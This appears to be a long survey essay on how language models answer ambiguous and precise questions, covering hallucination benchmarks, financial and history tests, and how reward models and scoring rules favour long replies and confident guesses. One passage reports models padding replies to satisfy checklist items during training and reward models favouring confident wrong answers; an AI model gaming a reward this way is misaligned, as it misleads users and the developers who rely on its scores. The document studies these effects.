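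### When every listed reading is wrong

Answering several readings of a question works only if they include the one the person meant. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied 500 exchanges from a Reddit forum, each with a question, an answer and the asker's reaction. In one, someone asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. The answer covered both chiropractors' training and whether people should call them "doctor". The asker thanked the writer and said they had wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

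In another exchange, someone asked why the TI-84, a school calculator, is still "so huge" when a phone can do much more. They meant its physical size, but the answer was about why schools still use it.

The researchers also gave the questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and told them to answer in at most five sentences. Two models had listed possible readings of each question, and a third checked which readings each answer addressed. On average, a model's answer covered 77 percent of the listed readings, while a person's covered 44 percent. People tended to pick one reading or negotiate the question's meaning with the asker.

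Model answers that covered many possibilities were not always closer to how people understood the question. Most human answers treated "Why can't I get drunk?" as a question about whether the person was drinking in a way that doesn't cause intoxication, while the models brought up the legal drinking age and interactions with medicines.

The 77 percent probably overstates how well the models did, because models wrote the list of readings. When six quiz players wrote their own readings for 30 of the questions, about a fifth of those readings were missing from the list. The questions are also more open than most precise questions, such as "Who played Annie?", for which a list of three versions will satisfy nearly everyone. The researchers also deliberately chose mostly exchanges in which the first answer had failed.

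The payoff example can also cover replies that leave out the intended reading. Suppose a reply that answers two readings includes the intended one with probability q, and the person writes back if it doesn't. Answering both is then worth 6 + 3q, which is still better than asking as long as q is above one third. A clarifying question that offers fixed options is no safer. In the chiropractor example, "Do you mean their training or their title?" would also have left out the intended reading, while an open question such as "What do you need to know about them?" would have allowed for it.

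## How do the failures differ between the humanities, finance and other subjects?

A language model can give a short, confident and wrong answer to either "What was the company's growth rate?" or "What caused the First World War?", but for different reasons. The first question doesn't specify what grew or over what period. The second is clear, but historians disagree about the answer. One large test that covers several subjects avoids both problems by using only questions with one agreed answer.

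### A test of precise questions in six domains

In November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 precise questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics.

A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models answer from memory, without searching. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to say that they don't know it.

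Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with each grade, the three main measures are

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent. So it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the remaining 61 percent of questions, which is 49.4 percent of the total. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, 39 − 49.4, or about −10.

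The table shows the same calculation for other models. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the figures for the two Fable models come from a September update by Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49.4% | −10.4 |
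| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 21.8% | −5.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 30.7% | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

The 2025 rates are rounded, so the result for Claude 4.1 Opus differs slightly from its official index of 4.8, the highest at the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but scored higher because it guessed less. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

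Fable 5.1 answered less than a quarter of all the questions wrongly, although its hallucination rate was nearly as high as GPT-5's. It gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions than Fable 5, so the two models tied on right answers minus wrong ones.

The latest results are on the live page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but its index implies that it answered 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it rarely guesses. Its hallucination rate is 11 percent, which implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and only about 5 percent wrongly. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered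 most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 isn't due to an easier test.

### Which model is best in which domain?

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

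All the models answer the same questions, so these rankings are a fair guide to which model knows most about a subject. They don't show which subject is hardest, because both the paper and the live page rescale the scores within each domain. The best model in every domain gets the top colour on the chart, however low its actual score.

The results may not apply outside the English-speaking world, because many of the sources come from the United States and the United Kingdom. Jackson and colleagues also note that questions written by GPT-5 may favour models from the same family.

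### The grade for the wrong level of detail

The "partially correct" grade is for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. For a question about the heating value of coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and "25" counts as partially correct. An answer can also be too detailed, such as "28.1 million" when the reference answer for a company's profit is $28 million.

However, the instructions to the grader are inconsistent. The grader must accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is "100 million", but must mark "1.5" as incorrect for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0, because it is "correct but incomplete".

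The partially correct grade doesn't measure excess detail in the usual sense. In one of the grader's examples, the question asks for an acronym, and a reply that also spells it out counts as fully correct. Models also have little chance to add claims, because they are told to give only the answer. The grade seems to be rare too. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions in the September test, and subtracting its right and wrong answers from that leaves about 2.4 percent as partially correct.

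The grading has no separate category for misreadings, so a model that gives the right date for the wrong treaty counts as hallucinating, just like one that invents a date.

### Why precise questions about money have several answers

AA-Omniscience filters out ambiguous questions, but people who ask about companies may not realise that their question is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks for a European company's 2023 revenue in dollars. At least four things can change the answer:

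- **The fiscal period.** If the company's year runs from April to March, "2023" could mean the year that ended in March 2023 or the one that began the following month.
- **The currency.** The company reports in euros, and the dollar figure depends on whether the conversion uses the average exchange rate for the year or the rate on its last day.
- **Restatements.** A company may later revise a past year's figures to correct an error, adopt a new accounting rule or leave out a business it has sold. The old and new reports then give different revenue for the same year.
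- **The definition.** Some companies report sales both with and without the excise duties they collect for the government.

For example, suppose the company first reported €10.0 billion for the fiscal year in question, including €0.4 billion in excise duties and €1.5 billion from a division it later sold. The average exchange rate was $1.08 per euro, and the year-end rate was $1.10. Even with the fiscal year settled, there are eight possible answers, from $8.7 billion to $11.0 billion. Each is correct on some basis, and a model could find support for most of them in a company report.

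The shortest sufficient answer therefore needs a number and a brief description of what it measures. "About $10.8 billion for the year to March 2024, as first reported, including excise duties" fits on one line and lets readers see whether they wanted a different figure.

*ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with the question "What is the growth rate?" A human analyst would probably ask whether the person means growth in revenue or in customers, and over what period. A language model tends to pick one meaning, such as revenue growth over the past year, and answer without mentioning the choice. Similarly, a model asked for an "efficiency ratio" might divide output by input when the user had a different formula in mind. These illustrations don't show how often models make such choices.

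The benchmark contains 1,420 questions on many subjects besides finance, based on published analyses of public data. One sample question is about the link between budgets and ratings for low-budget horror films, but does not define "low-budget". GPT-4o plays the user and gives the limit, $1 million, only if the model asks. A model that chooses another limit, states it clearly and calculates correctly would still probably fail, because the conversation ends with its answer and the grader expects a different number. The benchmark therefore favours clarifying questions over stated assumptions, although a real user could reply with the right limit.

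OpenAI's o3 did best, with 81 percent correct overall. Its score fell to 54 percent on the 103 tasks that had taken the most attempts to reconstruct from the published analysis.

### Why models get more figures wrong for large companies

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models 197,011 questions about the revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States. Each question had the form "What was the revenue of [company] in financial year [year]?", with years from 1980 to 2022. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models answered all the questions, and three costlier models answered a sample of 8,600.

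An answer counted as a success if its figure was within 10 percent of the true revenue and as a hallucination if the figure was further off. Replies with no figure were a third category.

The models gave correct figures more often for recent years and large companies. Llama 3 70B was right for 54 percent of companies in 2017 but 6 percent in 1995. The models also gave more wrong figures for large companies. The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed with a tenfold increase in market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares.

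| Model | Odds of a right figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

Both can rise because the models are less likely to leave out a figure when the company is large. The following invented numbers show how this works.

| Outcome per 100 questions | Small companies | Large companies |
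|---|---|---|
| Right figure | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong figure | 25 | 35 |
| No figure | 70 | 15 |
| Wrong figures as a share of all failures | 26% | 70% |
| Wrong figures as a share of figures given | 83% | 41% |

In this example, the model gives more wrong figures for large companies than for small ones, and it is much more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. But a figure it gives for a large company is still more likely to be right. The last row matters most to someone who has just received a number, and the row above it to a developer who wants the model to admit when it doesn't know.

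Shah and colleagues suggest that models may be more confident about large companies and recent years. This would fit the general effect of familiarity, which can make a model more likely to answer as well as more likely to be right. They also found the pattern outside finance. When they asked Llama 3 70B how many points Spanish football teams had won in a season, it did better on recent seasons and more successful clubs.

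The 10 percent margin hides some misreadings. Apple's revenue for fiscal 2022 was only 2.9 percent above its revenue for fiscal 2023, so a model that gave the wrong year's figure would have been marked correct. The study also can't separate invented figures from real ones that answer another question, so it would have counted Apple's revenue for a single quarter as a hallucination. The main results, including the effect of company size, held with margins of 5 and 20 percent.

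The models answered in February 2025 without searching. An assistant that looks up the accounts should make fewer recall errors, but it would still have to choose among the fiscal years, currencies and definitions.

### Misspelled, incomplete and everyday wording

People who aren't financial experts may also phrase questions badly. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, tested how much this matters with a benchmark called FailSafeQA. They gave 24 models long extracts from the annual reports of US companies, along with 220 questions and requests. Each had three altered versions:

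- The misspelled version contained typing errors or wrongly split words.
- The incomplete version resembled a search query. A full question about what the filings said on the capital conservation buffer became "Details on the capital conservation buffer mentioned?"
- The lay version avoided financial terms. "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" became "Why did the company make more money in 2017?"

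An LLM judge rated each reply from 1 to 6. The table shows the share of replies rated 4 or higher, which means the judge found them relevant and free of hallucinations. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Original | Misspelled | Incomplete | Lay wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97% | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
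| GPT-4o | 95% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Phi-3 mini | 86% | 85% | 78% | 79% |
| Average of all 24 | 93% | 92% | 91% | 89% |

Misspellings made little difference, but lay wording lowered the average by about four points. With 220 questions, one point is about two replies, so small gaps between models mean little.

Some of the drop with lay wording may come from how the questions were rewritten. "Make more money" could mean profit or revenue, and the two can rise for different reasons. A model that explained the rise in profit would have answered a reasonable reading of the question, but not the one the grader expected.

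The incomplete questions were also easier than many that people ask in practice. The model was given the right annual report, so the company and period were usually clear even when the question didn't name them. These models handled careless wording well, but the results don't show how they would answer "What was revenue?" without a document.

In a separate test in the paper, where the document was missing or irrelevant, o3-mini invented information in 41 percent of cases. That figure does not measure how the model handles reworded questions.

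Writer, the company behind the benchmark, also makes Palmyra-Fin, which had the highest combined score, 0.81. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.80. The combined score gives extra weight to declining to answer when the document is missing or irrelevant, which was Palmyra-Fin's strength.

### When a short answer is itself wrong

Many precise questions in the humanities are like those in any other subject. For example, a complete answer to when *Frankenstein* first appeared is just the year, 1818. A model may still repeat a popular mistake, such as crediting Alvin Goldman with the "fake barns" thought experiment, a puzzle about knowledge that he made famous but Carl Ginet first proposed. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include the question of who first proposed it as an example.

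Questions of interpretation are different because a one-word answer can hide a disagreement. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess believes she sees ghosts, and critics have argued both that the ghosts are real and that she imagines them. If someone asks whether the ghosts are real, a bare "yes" presents one side of a long dispute as fact. The minimal sufficient answer has to mention the dispute, but it can still be one sentence: "Critics disagree, because the story supports both readings."

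This kind of question may not be ambiguous. If everyone understands it the same way, a clarifying question would not help. The reply has to describe the state of the debate and, if the person wants a judgement, give one with a reason.

The opposite error is to treat a settled fact as a matter of opinion. If a model gives the publication date of *Frankenstein* and adds "although some historians dispute this", it has made a false claim. A grader therefore needs to know the subject well enough to tell which questions are still open.

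### What history exams reveal

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models Poland's school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. The exams contain 112 shorter questions and nine essay topics, and each model answered all of them three times. An experienced examiner checked the scores against the official marking scheme.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while pupils averaged 44.1 percent. Most models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 points, though the gap was negligible for the two top-scoring models. The exam papers and official answers are online, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

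The few failures included a kind of misreading. One question asked which of three documents was written first. Several models identified the documents correctly but put them in the wrong order. The two Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks every time, GPT-5.4 scored in one of its three attempts, and the other four models never scored. On a similar question from 2024, six of the eight models judged the order from what the sources described instead of from when and by whom they were written. A source about an early event can be written late, so these models were in effect ordering the events.

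In other errors, models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period, especially in questions about communist Poland. A reader who checked only the names would have missed this.

Some essay topics called for an argument against a given claim, but models often agreed with it. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against the claim in 66.7 percent of these essays, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 argued against it in 77.8 percent. These percentages are consistent with only nine essays per model, so they are rough. The marks barely reflected the error, since essays with the wrong stance averaged 14.68 out of 15 and those with the expected stance averaged 14.69.

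Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay tasks reward fluent writing over historical thinking. A more generous explanation is that the marking scheme credits a well-supported argument on either side, which is reasonable when historians disagree. Either way, the score doesn't measure whether a model followed the instruction to argue against the claim.

### How much of history can a marking scheme cover?

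Language models did less well on a harder test, described in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Historians wrote 400 questions about the exams that China's emperors used to select officials for over 1,300 years. They also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, which a language model applied to the replies. Even the most advanced of the 18 models tested struggled with the complex research questions.

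The historians discarded questions that were too contested for stable marking criteria. The reference answers to the remaining questions list the competing views on unsettled points. But only 97 of the criteria, less than 1 percent, concern how well a reply brings different viewpoints together. About 59 percent concern whether a reply presents the facts and organises them well. The test therefore covers expert knowledge of history much more thoroughly than disagreement between historians.

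Its criteria may also reward length. Questions that require explaining a single term have an average of 18 criteria each, and factual questions have 26. One factual question includes the instruction to "briefly explain" how entry inspections prevented cheating. A two-sentence answer might satisfy the person who asked but leave many of the criteria unmet. Such a test can reveal missing knowledge, but it is a poor measure of whether a model's answers include too much.

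Some questions require an essay in the style of an exam candidate, which tests literary form as well as history. The sample in the paper places the candidate in the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign and gives the year as 1749, but the 46th year was 1781. A careful model would point out this contradiction before writing the essay.

### Why these tests can't rank the subjects

History looks almost solved on the Polish exam and very hard on the Chinese exam questions, largely because the questions and the marking differ. Such differences would also distort a comparison between history and finance, because neither subject has a fixed level of difficulty.

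The next table uses invented numbers to show how misleading this can be. In this example, the model is better at history than at finance on both easy and hard questions.

| | History | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to easy questions | 95% | 90% |
| Right answers to hard questions | 40% | 30% |
| Share of the test that is easy | 20% | 80% |
| Overall score | 51% | 78% |

Finance gets the higher overall score only because its test contains more easy questions. In real results, the ranking of subjects can also change with difficulty. In FaithQA, GPT-4o did better on history than on technology when questions had few conditions, but the reverse was true when they had many.

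AA-Omniscience has this problem too, even though it uses the same method in every domain. It tested its questions on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult. A domain's average score therefore depends on how strict that selection was as well as on what models know about the subject.

A fair comparison across subjects would pair each history question with a finance question about an equally familiar topic, with as many conditions and possible readings and an answer of similar length. Graders would also have to score excess detail, misreading and added claims separately. AA-Omniscience covers several subjects but doesn't match its questions this way or separate the failures, and the finance and history tests each cover one subject.

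Human scores could serve as a rough common scale for comparing subjects. The Polish study compares models with pupils who took the same exams, and researchers could do the same for other school subjects. If models led pupils by 50 points in history and 20 in economics, that would suggest the models are relatively strong in history. The comparison would be imperfect because different pupils choose different subjects, and a model that gains marks by writing more could widen its lead without giving better answers.

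## Why does training favour long and immediate answers?

A marking scheme with 26 criteria for one factual question gives more marks to a reply that covers more points. Post-training can make an assistant's replies longer in the same way, because developers adjust the assistant to raise a score that often rises with length. Other scoring rules give no marks for "I don't know" or for a clarifying question, which favours an immediate answer.

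### From preferences to a reward for length

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes two replies, A and B, to the same question.
2. A person, or another language model, picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that predicts these choices. The standard formula is P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent.
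4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its replies get a higher r, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

A reward model can learn to favour length even if no rater is biased towards it. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with a long and a short reply. In 40 pairs the question needs an explanation, and raters prefer the longer reply in 30 of them because it is more complete. The other 60 pairs answer precise questions, and raters split evenly between the long and short replies. The longer reply wins 60 of the 100 comparisons. A reward model that detects length but not the kind of question will learn a score difference of ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, in favour of long replies. It will then apply that bonus to precise questions, where the raters had no preference.

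Training can amplify this small difference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for an assistant that has fully adapted to its reward:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for change. If β is 0.1, a score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a long reply by about 58. An assistant that gave the long reply to half of all precise questions before training would give it to 98 percent afterwards. If β is 1, the share rises only to 60 percent.

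Real reward models respond to much more than length, and training usually stops short of this limit. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data, however many comparisons it includes, may not distinguish a feature that raters value from one that merely accompanies it.

### How much of the improvement was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on small Llama models. They used three sets of preferences: human choices between long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To separate length from other factors, they grouped replies by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after training within each band.

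| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average reply before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

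On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from writing longer replies. Replies on Stack were already close to the length limit, which may be why other features contributed more to the gain there.

The last row comes from a separate experiment. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only by how close they came to a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, and the resulting assistants won about as often as those trained on real preferences. Training for length must have changed more than the word count. A preference for length among the language models that judged the comparisons wouldn't explain the result, because the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48 percent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, although these replies were longer than those of the length-trained assistants. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the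 penalty for change discouraged repetition, so the assistants filled the space with more description.

The reward models relied on length more heavily than the raters' choices seem to justify. Among replies to the same prompt, length and reward correlated at 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones reduced the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than chance. Balancing also discarded some of the data, which may explain part of the fall.

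Language models have since taken over much of the rating, and early ones favoured long answers even more than people did. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's. Both tended to pick the longer reply, but GPT-4 agreed with people much more often when they had picked the longer reply than when they had picked the shorter one. On a measure of this gap, where 0 means equal agreement in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

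### Newer reward models and judges

A longer reply may be better for reasons unrelated to length, so later studies rewrote replies to change one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The reward models and LLM judges it tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. These averages don't show the size of the gap for length alone.

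By 2026, the bias towards long answers had reversed in some reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems, then lengthened the correct one from about 171 words to 477. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer models picked it less often, so they could prefer a short incorrect solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

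LLM judges have changed too. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded one of two answers with redundant phrases and told every judge to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it. When the better answer was padded, each of the five changed its verdict in more than 5 percent of cases beyond what chance would produce. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because a judge that penalises padding would look accurate.

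Other 2026 results vary with the judge and the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on one standard question set, but cautioned against generalising this result to other tasks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured longer replies regardless of content, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised filler. All five usually preferred a complete reply to a truncated one, as they should.

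Even if many newer judges penalise padding, they may still reward extra facts, which may be one reason assistants still write too much. The tests of these judges mostly add words without adding information, but additional information was the largest part of the excess that Poddar and colleagues found. In a small test in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored "Rome" higher than "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" as the answer to a question about the capital of Italy, although the addition is true. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one question and one reward model.

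### Checklists that reward coverage

Some newer training scores replies with a checklist, or rubric, instead of an overall preference. A grader awards points for each item a reply satisfies. Length then helps mainly because longer replies tend to cover more items.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges rewarded completeness rather than length. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for all six judges. But when the study compared two models, one averaging about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, their mean scores were nearly identical, at 0.875 and 0.868.

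A checklist that requires more than the user needs will still reward excess detail. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared two models' concise, default and detailed replies to the same 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median reply grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length. A doctor may want a long answer to such a case, but the same kind of checklist would be a poor way to grade answers to a precise question.

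In a training experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replies grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the model satisfied more checklist items that rewarded including something. Items that rewarded leaving something out had almost no link with length. The paper describes these findings as correlations. Training with a checklist doesn't always lengthen replies. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on a different kind of health checklist shortened the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens. The checklist's content probably matters more than whether one is used.

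### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The pressure to answer immediately has a simpler source in how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance that the guess is right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a major reason models still make things up is that benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an abstention below an answer with some invented content.

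A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a test's designer wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t, an error should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

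| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The AA-Omniscience index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which puts its threshold at 50 percent.

A revised version of the argument shows how ordinary grading can discourage a developer from reducing errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 4,326 precise questions. They then added a check in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

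| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For every hundred questions put to GPT-5, it prevented 30 errors but also removed 7 right answers. The check would still lower every model's rank on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

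This experiment tests the scoring rule rather than the training. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence models because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and designs. But they didn't train models under different scoring rules to see whether guessing changed. In the AbstentionBench comparison, two models abstained less after reasoning training. This comes closer to that test, although the training changed more than the grading.

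Models sometimes abstain instead of guessing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. If its confidence was accurate, this is the best threshold for a test that deducts about 0.6 points for an error. The result doesn't show where the threshold came from.

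Reward models may add to the pressure by favouring a confident tone. All five that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher without "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When the right answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. But training with such a reward model doesn't necessarily make an assistant sound more confident. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of these five reward models and no length penalty, the confidence it expressed stayed at the starting level.

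### Why clarifying questions lose

Right-or-wrong grading gives a clarifying question zero points, just like an abstention. Preference ratings can also disadvantage it, because its benefit comes one turn later.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a question about "football", where GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word. Suppose ten people send such a question, six meaning American football and four meaning soccer. A direct answer about American football gives six of them what they want, while a clarifying question doesn't give anyone an answer yet. If raters see only that first reply, the six have good reason to prefer the answer, and it wins even if the other four all prefer the question.

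Asking a clarifying question gives better results after one more turn. If the model knows both answers, it can then give all ten people the right one, while the direct answer still satisfies only six. But if raters judge only the first reply, their ratings don't reflect this, so the reward model learns to score direct answers above clarifying questions, and the assistant learns to ask fewer questions.

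Zhang and colleagues present this as speculation about why commercial models seldom ask clarifying questions. Their experiment supports it indirectly, because small models trained on ratings made after the next turn did better than those trained on ordinary ratings. But the users were simulated, and the main comparison did not count the effort of sending another message. That effort can make it better for a model to state an assumption and answer than to ask.

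### Other explanations for long answers

Assistants may also have learned to be long-winded from their early training text. Web pages and reference works often surround a fact with background, and a model trained to continue such text may do the same. This could explain how long replies were before preference training, but not why they grew afterwards. In the 2023 experiments, the WebGPT model's average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230 with no change in its early training.

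Early training helps explain wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained only to predict text will have an error rate on arbitrary facts at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, so whether the errors persist depends partly on how answers are scored.

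Uncertainty may lengthen some answers too, though the evidence for that is a correlation and doesn't cover the excess on easy questions.

Users' wish for more detail may be part of the reason. The human raters in both 2023 studies leaned towards longer replies, some of which were probably more complete. The controlled rewrites are better evidence, because people and reward models judged the same pairs. They disagreed about list formatting in only about 15 percent of cases, so a reward model that favours lists mostly reflects what people like. Bharadwaj and colleagues found substantial disagreement about length, which a shared taste for detail can't explain. However, their raters were judging replies to other people's questions. Someone who needed the answer might have been less patient with a long reply, or more interested in the detail.

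The remaining explanation is that developers choose how much their assistants write. ChatGPT's early training relied on human feedback, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo had the least excess text in YapBench, so preference training does not always produce a wordy assistant. The newer reward models that penalise length show that developers can even reverse the bias by curating the data. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for each token, replies became shorter, which is direct evidence that the reward affects length. But all the training experiments here used small open models. They show that a reward for length can make an assistant wordy, but they don't measure how much of a commercial assistant's wordiness comes from such a reward and how much its developer intended.

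## What reduces these failures, and what does each remedy cost?

Developers can change how they train a model, but anyone can ask it for a shorter answer. Doing so removed much of the extra text in tests by Poddar and colleagues. The main risk is that the model leaves out something the person needed.

### Asking for a shorter answer

In *Say Less, Mean Better* (November 2026), Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues measured both the saving and the loss. They put 330 questions to three small open models from 2023 and 2024, with and without an instruction to give a complete answer in about 200 words. They also tried making the models stop earlier by raising the probability of the token that ends a reply as the reply got longer. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and marked it incomplete if it broke off or missed part of the request.

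| Method | Fewer tokens | Broke off | Incomplete | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.7% | 14.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction | 45.3% | 0.6% | 22.0% | 8.07 |
| Early stopping at any point | 32.6% | 59.3% | 55.2% | 7.51 |
| Instruction, and early stopping only at natural breaks | 47.6% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 8.04 |

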